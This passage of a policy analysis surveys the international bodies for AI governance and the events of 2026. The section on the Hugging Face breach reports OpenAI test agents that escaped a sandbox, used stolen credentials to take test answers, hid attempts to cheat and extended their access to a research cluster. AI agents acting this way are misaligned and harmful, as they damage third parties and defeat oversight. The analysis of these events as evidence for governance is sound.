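The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in England. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link such institutes in a network, which started in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

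The members' own staff do the work, and their resources differ widely. The figures below date from the institutes' early days.

| Member | Money announced | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £100 million to start | |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | |
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | |
| United States | $10 million in 2024 | |
| Singapore | S$10 million a year | |
| South Korea | 10–20 billion won a year | At least 30 planned |
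| Japan | | About 23 |

Britain and the United States have dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI offices. The British office became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June, the US government renamed its office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the extra job of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign rules. In October 2026, the US office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

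In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety", as MLex noted in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a stronger focus on the science of testing and announced that the UK would coordinate the network.

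The network's founding statement promised a new phase of cooperation on AI safety. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* instead justifies the work on the grounds that trust in AI and its adoption depend on understanding how the systems behave. The members were running joint tests before the name change and have continued to write testing guidance since, so the new name may make little difference day to day. It could matter more if someone proposed giving the network new powers, because a group devoted to measurement has less reason to ask for them than one devoted to safety.

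The network's output is technical. In one joint exercise, the institutes tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Swahili. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the leaders of the work and lists every founding member of the network except the United States as a participant. Another exercise, in July 2025, looked at how testers can tell whether AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, leak sensitive information or are open to cyberattack.

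The members then began to write down what they agreed on. The UK AISI published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* before the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, and the US government published the same conclusions in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a fuller guide, *Best Practice*. It covers automated evaluation of language models, in which software puts a large set of questions to a model and scores the answers. Testers can use the guide to choose an evaluation that fits their purpose.

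In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said many AI companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common testing rules. An inspectorate would need such rules too. Without them, a model could pass in Tokyo and fail in London only because the questions were worded differently.

The network can't require anyone to use its guide. Among its members, the European Union's AI Office has the clearest legal powers over developers. It can demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, evaluate the models, and order changes if it finds a serious risk. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. These powers under the AI Act began only in August 2026, so the office has had little time to use them. They also belong to the European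 Union alone. If its testers found a dangerous flaw, the network's arrangements wouldn't oblige the United States or South Korea to act on it.

### What has changed after government tests

The best evidence that government testing can change a product comes from voluntary testing arrangements between AI companies and the British and American institutes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on its user's behalf. By combining the flaws with another technique, testers could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The same month, Anthropic reported that the two institutes had found a weakness in its safeguards so serious that it restructured them.

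Those are real improvements, but the accounts come from the companies, which benefit from making the cooperation look fruitful and can leave out advice they ignored. The tests also depended on access that companies could refuse. Politico reported in April 2024 that many companies hadn't let the institutes test their most advanced models before release.

There seems to be no public case of an institute's findings delaying the release of a frontier model. The US restriction on foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos in June 2026 did affect a release, but the US government imposed it for its own national security reasons, without involving the network. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a paper from the think tank Central European Institute of Asian Studies, treats such measures as a diplomatic problem. It groups the changes in access to Anthropic's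 models with American pre-release reviews of frontier models, and suggests that they make China look like the steadier partner.

### The International AI Safety Report

Thirty countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned a shared report on what scientists know about the risks of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, led the 96 experts who published the first full edition in January 2025. A shorter update in October covered models that reason before they answer. The second edition, described earlier, appeared in February 2026. The UK government provides the secretariat, so the report depends heavily on one country's money and goodwill.

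The International AI Safety Report's most quoted idea is the "evidence dilemma", which is similar to the Collingridge dilemma. The report doesn't tell governments whether acting too early or too late is the worse mistake, because its mandate is to describe the science and leave policy to them.

The International AI Safety Report has no authority over anyone. The United States, home to most of the leading companies, withheld its support from the 2026 edition. It is hard to identify a law or a release decision that the report changed, though an assessment of this kind is more likely to influence officials' assumptions than to produce a traceable decision. Its clearest achievement is speed. The experts delivered a full report in about 15 months and an update nine months later, without having to wait for the United Nations to agree on the panel's members.

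### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies with one resolution on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarize the evidence for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of states in which companies and researchers also take part. Both deal only with non-military AI. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources, so neither began with a large budget.

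The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel started with wide support, but US opposition was awkward because the United States has jurisdiction over most of the companies whose records the panel would want to see. The panel has no right to demand those records. It published a brief in September 2026.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its rules have the co-chairs write a summary, so the delegates did not have to negotiate a binding text. The next session is due in New York in 2027.

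Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that the panel and the Dialogue cannot lead to binding regulation, and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty on AI. He describes the UN as "in tatters". He seems right about the law under the two bodies' present mandates. The Assembly could give the panel a new task, such as drafting a legal instrument, a possibility Magliveras considers, but states would still have to sign and ratify the result.

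A binding AI treaty exists outside the UN, but states have been slow to join it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Magliveras reports that nearly two years later, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 and launched it in June 2020 with 15 founding members, a number that grew to 29 by the end of 2022. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, provides its secretariat. In 2024 the two combined their AI work under the partnership's name, with 44 member countries, including the United States but not China.

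Working groups of outside experts studied responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation, with support from centres in Montreal and Paris. Of these subjects, only responsible AI is close to the risks that a safety body would handle. The OECD had already adopted AI principles in 2019, which it revised in 2024. It now also runs a scheme in which developers publish answers to standard questions about how they manage risk. Governments and companies follow all of this voluntarily.

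The partnership is the oldest of the six bodies and has the least to do with frontier AI. It has produced many reports, but it cannot point to a dangerous model that a developer changed because of one. That is a harsh standard, because its founders wanted to encourage responsible use of AI in general, not to create a safety body.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. WAICO will be based in Shanghai, and Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding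 nations* (2026) reports that it is outside the UN system.

More countries joined over the summer. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. By November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report by 曹 and 孙 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua.

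The agreement establishing WAICO takes effect only once three states have ratified it. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's government accepted it in a decision published on 18 November, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). No third ratification was known by early December, so WAICO probably did not yet legally exist.

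WAICO's charter gives it more of the formal structure of an international organisation than the other five bodies have. A Council of all the members takes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. Members pay annual dues on the Universal Postal Union's scale, which has ten contribution classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and WAICO may earn income from its projects. A member can leave with a year's notice.

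The Council has to seek consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of those could pass a decision, so no country, including China, has a veto. Magliveras worries that in the early days, with only three members, two would be a quorum and a single vote in favour might be enough if the other member abstained.

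Earlier bodies used voting rules like these to avoid deadlock, but WAICO has little to vote on. Its listed functions include training people, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, encouraging open-source software, and coordinating rules and technical standards. Addressing AI risks is one of its four stated purposes, but none of its three announced priorities concerns the safety of frontier models. In July, Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) said that membership would put no unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. The charter also limits WAICO to civilian AI.

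Magliveras thinks WAICO could still adopt binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to leave the organisation out of its talks. CEIAS expects less, and suggests that WAICO may help China more by winning it partners and support for its positions at the UN than by shaping the rules directly. SESEC leaves open whether members will have a real say or end up adopting Chinese standards. The promise about constraints fits CEIAS's reading better, since a government that joins for cheap access to models has no reason to vote for limits on them.

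### Where the bodies stand on the ladder

| Body | Assess the science | Set standards | Inspect | License or restrict | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute network | Yes, through joint tests | Voluntary testing methods | No; members test under their own arrangements | No | No; the EU can fine on its own market |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| UN scientific panel | Yes | No | No | No | No |
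| UN Global Dialogue | Discusses it | Discusses them | No | No | No |
| Global Partnership on AI | Yes, on AI policy in general | Voluntary OECD principles | No | No | No |
| WAICO | Joint research planned | May coordinate them | No | No | No |

Four of the six bodies assess evidence, so this most basic function already seems crowded. Some duplication is useful, because a government that distrusts a British-run report may accept the same finding from a UN panel. But the same few hundred specialists can write only so many assessments, and a seventh body doing this work would add less than one team of inspectors would.

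Membership in these bodies is split along the US-China rivalry that a safety body would have to manage. The United States belongs to the network and the Global Partnership, while China belongs to neither and leads WAICO. Kenya is the only country in both the network and WAICO. Of these organisations, only the UN includes both the United States and China, and shared membership does little to guarantee their cooperation, as the US vote against the panel shows.

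The UN's advisers allowed 6 to 12 months to set up scientific assessment. They recommended the panel in September 2024. The General Assembly took 11 months to create it and nearly six more to approve its members, and the panel's first brief came two years after the recommendation. That was about 13 months after the resolution creating the panel, which is close to the estimate. Governments spent the other 11 months deciding on a body that could not order them to do anything. Verification, for which the advisers allowed 36 months, would presumably also need a long negotiation first.

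The institute network was faster, holding its first meeting six months after an agreement in Seoul, because its members didn't need a treaty and already had offices or were opening them. Its guide to automated testing came 20 months later, within the 12 to 24 months the advisers had allowed for standards, but the guide covers only one kind of test and is voluntary.

### A first stage, or a way to put off the next one

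These bodies could grow stronger, as the early IAEA and the Financial Stability Forum did. AI institutes now have staff who can test frontier models and who have colleagues abroad using similar methods. If governments decided next year to hold inspections, they could recruit inspectors from these institutes.

The IAEA's statute provided for safeguards from the beginning, although the agency was slow to use that power. The network has no comparable unused power. WAICO's Council can create subsidiary bodies, but WAICO's sponsors have advertised the absence of constraints. The Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement, called for the panel and the Dialogue. Its 2027 review may be the closest thing to a scheduled occasion for considering whether they need more authority.

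On the less hopeful reading, the bodies let governments appear to act. A minister can send scientists to a panel, host a summit and sign a statement without upsetting a company or a trading partner. But there is no good evidence that any of the six bodies has reduced the pressure for a stronger one. Showing this would require finding governments that were ready to accept inspection and settled for a panel instead. The UN advisers chose a panel and a dialogue over an agency after finding little appetite for an agency, so the panel does not seem to have displaced one.

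The record since 2023 gives little support to the hope that the current arrangement is a first stage. AI systems have become far more capable, while the international bodies have gained members, documents and new names but no new right to inspect developers. Binding authority has grown in Brussels and Washington, where officials could already make law. If a member of the network regarded the arrangement as a first stage, it could show this by giving another member's institute a legal right to test its own companies' models, but no member is known to have done so.

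## The events of 2026 as a test of whether warnings lead to action

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By the end of September, the UN Security Council had met to discuss losing control of AI, and the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. But by early December, no government was known to have agreed to let an international body inspect its AI developers.

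If incidents make it easier to create institutions, the breach should have led governments to do things they wouldn't have done otherwise. Some of the actions taken in 2026 were already under way before anyone outside the two companies knew about the breach.

### May and June

When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in mid-May, they agreed to open a dialogue on AI. Trump praised Xi lavishly afterwards, while Xi was much more restrained (WBUR, *China's take on the Trump summit*, 2026). The commitment was modest, and the AI results of this summit and the next one in September amounted to agreements to improve communication about risks (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The idea was not new, since American and Chinese officials had held a round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024.

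Two companies asked for much more in June. Anthropic published research arguing that its Claude models already wrote most of the code in its own software, and that the world had no tools for deliberately pacing this kind of acceleration. It also said that slowing AI development would probably be good, if it were possible. The following week, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

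In the same post, Altman and Pachocki described their plan to build an automated AI researcher and expected that AI might do a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because in the two-state game described earlier, a player can sincerely prefer that everybody hold back and still race as long as nobody else holds back.

### The breach of Hugging Face

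OpenAI was giving a cybersecurity test to two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, in a sandbox meant to isolate them from other systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models found a previously unknown software flaw that gave them access to the internet. They then used stolen credentials and other flaws to enter Hugging Face's live systems and take the answers to the test.

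Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI did not connect the activity to its own testing until days later. An inspector who relied on what OpenAI knew would therefore have learned of the breach later than Hugging Face did.

In September, the UN's scientific panel published a brief with more details of the case. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN news report carried by Global Issues, puts the number of agents at around 1,200. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool that was not designed for communication between agents. They also gained administrator access, concealed attempts to cheat on the tests, and extended their activity to an OpenAI research cluster.

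Sources disagree about when the attack took place. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the Security Council that it was in July, and the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) gives the same month. The UN's news report places the hack between May and July. Both accounts could be right if the longer period covers all the agents' unauthorised activity and the break-in came near its end. In that case, some of the activity was already under way in June, when OpenAI's leaders were calling for an organisation that could slow development.

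The breach also nearly tested the trigger idea. In its safety policy, OpenAI has promised to pause development at a "critical" level of risk until it can build better controls. Several outside experts told *Fortune* that the episode may have reached that level. OpenAI didn't confirm this. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, restricted researchers' access to it, and never meant to release it.

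That may have been a sensible response, but nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to decide whether it was enough. The threshold was written before the incident, but only OpenAI could declare that it had been met, and OpenAI would then have had to stop work. This is partly why Barten and his co-authors want public safety institutes to make that decision.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, after news of the breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Pachocki, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

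The signers wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to check that every company was doing so. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but worry about where the technology is heading.

The signers were asking for lead time. The request was fairly modest, since research on verification can begin without a treaty, and it would be hard to call premature, because the work would take years. Many of the signers were worried about recursive self-improvement before the breach, so the incident probably added urgency and signatures.

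### Three days at the United Nations

The UN panel published its brief on Monday 21 September. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that researchers had long expected three conditions to lead to a loss of control: a goal that the developers didn't intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said that all three had occurred together in a real system over the summer.

The panel identified two failures. The first was poor basic cybersecurity, which a company can correct quickly. The second, which concerned the panel more, was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they do. Its experts questioned whether today's safeguards would work on agents that could understand and plan around them. The second failure is harder for an international body to deal with, because there is no reliable fix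 yet that inspectors could require.

Finland and Norway also led a group of 22 countries that Monday in declaring that people must keep control of AI. In his farewell speech the next day, António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of the technology, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). During the week's debate, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier.

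France used its presidency of the Security Council that month to call a ministerial meeting on frontier AI for 23 September. The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

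Bengio told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The table combines that report with the Center on International Cooperation's account and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

| Speaker | Position |
|---|---|
| France | AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get, so it is a matter for the Council |
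| United States | Dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" |
| China | On the opposite side from the United States, in favour of global guardrails |
| Yoshua Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting, and agreements that promote AI which is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels for warnings |
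| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow bans that every country can support, ways to verify commitments, common tests, and notice of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did, and more open-source AI |

Britain convened the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. Since then, Britain has put most of its effort into testing and scientific assessment, and has declined to back a ban on superintelligence.

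The American position, which White House science adviser Michael Kratsios presented, left little room for any agency. China's position is harder to judge. Beijing risked little by supporting global rules while it expected Washington to block them, and it hasn't publicly offered to let foreign inspectors examine a Chinese developer. China's new organisation, WAICO, has promised members no unnecessary constraints.

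The four outside speakers disagreed on much. Delangue warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions, and said that a few companies or countries holding powerful AI was a bigger risk than the power of AI itself. Yet all four wanted better incident reporting. In Xinhua's account, none of them asked the Council for an organisation that could halt a training run, which was roughly what OpenAI's leaders had proposed in June. Amodei came closest by asking for ways to verify commitments.

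### The US-China incident channel

Trump hosted Xi in Washington later that week. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs but quoted analysts who thought the small steps worthwhile. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw them as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

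The two governments described the dialogue differently. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the next exchange would happen "by November". China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and said "in November", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The missing details mattered more. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, though some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". For example, it's unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would have qualified, since the models of an American company, OpenAI, attacked a mostly American target, and OpenAI didn't know for days. In mid-November,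 EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't name the channel's staff or explain what would follow an alert.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow development.

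Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but hadn't discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation that tried to control and suppress the technology.

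The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him referring once to "any military decisions" and once only to "major" operations. The narrower wording would leave out many drone strikes. A week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement extends a promise from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

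Both governments had scheduled a formal session of the dialogue for November, but by early December neither was known to have announced one. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What the breach changed

The June calls for a way to slow development and the agreement between Trump and Xi to hold a dialogue both came before the breach became public, so its disclosure cannot have prompted either. Bessent was already working on the incident channel at talks with Chinese officials on the weekend of 19–20 September, so neither the UN panel's brief nor the Security Council meeting can have given him the idea. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirms that the two teams discussed AI just before the summit.

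The breach itself might have prompted the incident-reporting channel, since governments could be expected to add one to a planned dialogue after an incident embarrassed a leading company. The breach also gave the UN panel the subject of its first brief and was part of the background to France's Security Council meeting. The panel produced a useful account of the breach in only about two months, which supports Wilkinson and her co-authors' view that a crisis mostly speeds up channels that already exist.

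Chernobyl is a good comparison because it also led to a duty to warn other countries, within five months. Washington and Beijing agreed on their channel about two months after the breach, but it covers only the two of them, and there is no public definition of what they must report. The Chernobyl negotiators could start from guidelines the IAEA had already written, while the Council's speakers were still asking for a common definition for AI incidents.

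Nobody gained the power to inspect, license or punish a developer. The United States rejected the general idea in advance, though not all of those powers were formally proposed and voted down. These events therefore give mixed support to the claim that only a crisis moves states. Governments agreed to hold talks without a crisis, and the breach led them to agree to further talks on a somewhat better-defined subject.

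### Why the response was small

One possible reason is that the breach did little visible damage. The agents stole the answers to a test, and Fortune reported in September that they had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The damage was closer to that of Three Mile Island than Chernobyl. The breach also didn't harm all major powers roughly equally, which Wilkinson and colleagues consider most likely to produce cooperation. A different incident affected Australia, but its government learned of it too late to influence what the UN was already doing.

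But the US government has not always waited for harm before acting. In June it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models because of what they could do. After officials found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, the government forced the company to delay the full rollout and release the model in restricted tiers. The administration was willing to intervene in a product launch because of a model's capabilities, but it wanted to do so alone.

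American policy explains more. Before the breach, the United States had opposed the UN panel in February and withheld its support from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and it still opposed global governance afterwards. In September Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argued similarly in November, calling the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

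Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Such restrictions could give Washington leverage for the chip bargain that Belfield proposes, but Bessent did not offer China that exchange in his reported remarks. The bargain would also be worth less to China if it expects to make enough chips of its own, and Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they were still allowed to buy.

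US opposition is only part of the explanation. The 22 countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian declaration could have founded a small agency without the US, as Chesterman and Hall had urged them to do in July, but there is no sign that they tried. They may have feared losing access to American models, or they may have found a declaration easier to agree on in a week.

Many people also distrusted the companies. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to list their shares in 2026, which raised concerns that obligations to shareholders would come before safety. A company preparing to sell shares might welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford, and the Trump administration later made that accusation about the request for an antitrust exemption. Hugging Face also has an interest in open-source AI, which Delangue recommended to the Council.

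Distrust of the companies can justify opposite policies, though. The administration cited it to refuse the companies' requests. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, cited it in calling for much tougher public rules, including licences, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement. If distrust had been the main obstacle, one would expect governments to reject the companies' proposals and write stricter ones. Few did, so distrust seems to have been a convenient argument more often than a cause of inaction.

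The last explanation is that it's too early to tell whether the warnings will lead to action. By the start of December, less than five months had passed since the statement by the companies' employees. The G20 took seven months after Lehman Brothers collapsed to create the Financial Stability Board, and it had an existing organisation to enlarge. On that timetable, a new AI body wouldn't be late until about February 2027. This is a fair defence of the governments that are still negotiating, but a weaker one for the United States, which has said it doesn't want an agency rather than asking for more time to design one.

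American policy has the best evidence of the four, because it was consistent before and after the breach and officials stated it openly. More visible harm might have changed that policy, but we can't tell from the events of 2026.

### What one unfinished case can show

Suppose that under one theory a breach like this leads to a binding international body half the time, and under a rival theory one time in ten. Someone who finds the two equally plausible should lower her confidence in the first from 50% to about 36% if she learns that no such body ever followed. In December 2026, she knows only that none has followed yet. If only a quarter of the bodies that eventually follow such incidents would exist this soon, her confidence should fall only to about 47%. These numbers are invented, but for any reasonable choice of numbers, the events so far should barely change anyone's mind about how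 often incidents lead to institutions.

Zaidi and Dafoe study the early nuclear years by paying less attention to the outcome than to how people reached it, and that approach is more useful here. The victim discovered the breach before the developer understood it, which strengthens the case for letting outsiders report incidents directly to an international body. OpenAI alone decided whether its threshold applied. Incident reporting attracted support from a scientist, three rival companies and the two leading powers, although the two powers did not share their version with anyone else.

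Some decisions in 2027 could provide more evidence. Democrats take control of the US Congress in January, although only the president can negotiate a treaty, and the UN's Global Dialogue meets in New York in May. The US-China channel is a clearer test because its two members can improve it at any time. If, without a new breach to prompt them, they published a list of incidents that each must report, that would be better evidence against the crisis theory than anything that happened in 2026.

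## Forecasts of the time available and surveys of support

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If governments began work on an international agency in January 2027 and moved as fast as they did to create the International Atomic Energy Agency after Eisenhower's 1953 speech, the new agency would open in August 2030. Whether that is too late depends on whether OpenAI meets its target and how dangerous such a system would be.

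### How much AI research AI already does

By its own measurements, OpenAI met an earlier goal in 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

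In October the agents completed 46% of researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate. The agents' skills were also uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed 75% of the time on complex code for inference, the process of running finished models.

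Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development its Claude models lead. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The share led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind these figures.

Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examine its internal data. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could have helped competitors. An international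 inspectorate would face the same difficulty if it had to persuade governments with evidence it couldn't show them.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A treaty with a trigger would need someone to settle that kind of disagreement.

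### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours an international agreement to slow AI down, revised its estimates five days after METR published. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. It defines this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

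Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave a forecast of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, as did extending Anthropic's figures on automation. Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work pointed to mid-2028. These methods rely heavily on recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the previous estimate. In August, even the group's most aggressive model put the chance of the acceleration the group inferred from METR's report at less than 4%. Lifland and his co-authors conclude that their model was wrong and say their new post may contain errors because they published it quickly.

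In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the report should have surprised people less, since the companies had been describing much the same trend. He notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. OpenAI is more cautious. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and computing power may also limit progress.

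OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI, and the AI Futures Project wants governments to act urgently, so all three have an interest in predicting rapid progress. But forecasters with less at stake have recently underestimated how fast AI would advance.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

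Todd's own forecasts on LEAP, a panel that regularly questions experts, superforecasters and the public, also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. By September the score had reached 94%.

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they said would take six months tended to take six to 18. Applying the same rule to OpenAI's target as of September 2026 gives a range from March 2028 to March 2031. An agency that opened in August 2030 might therefore be in time, but only if OpenAI were unusually late.

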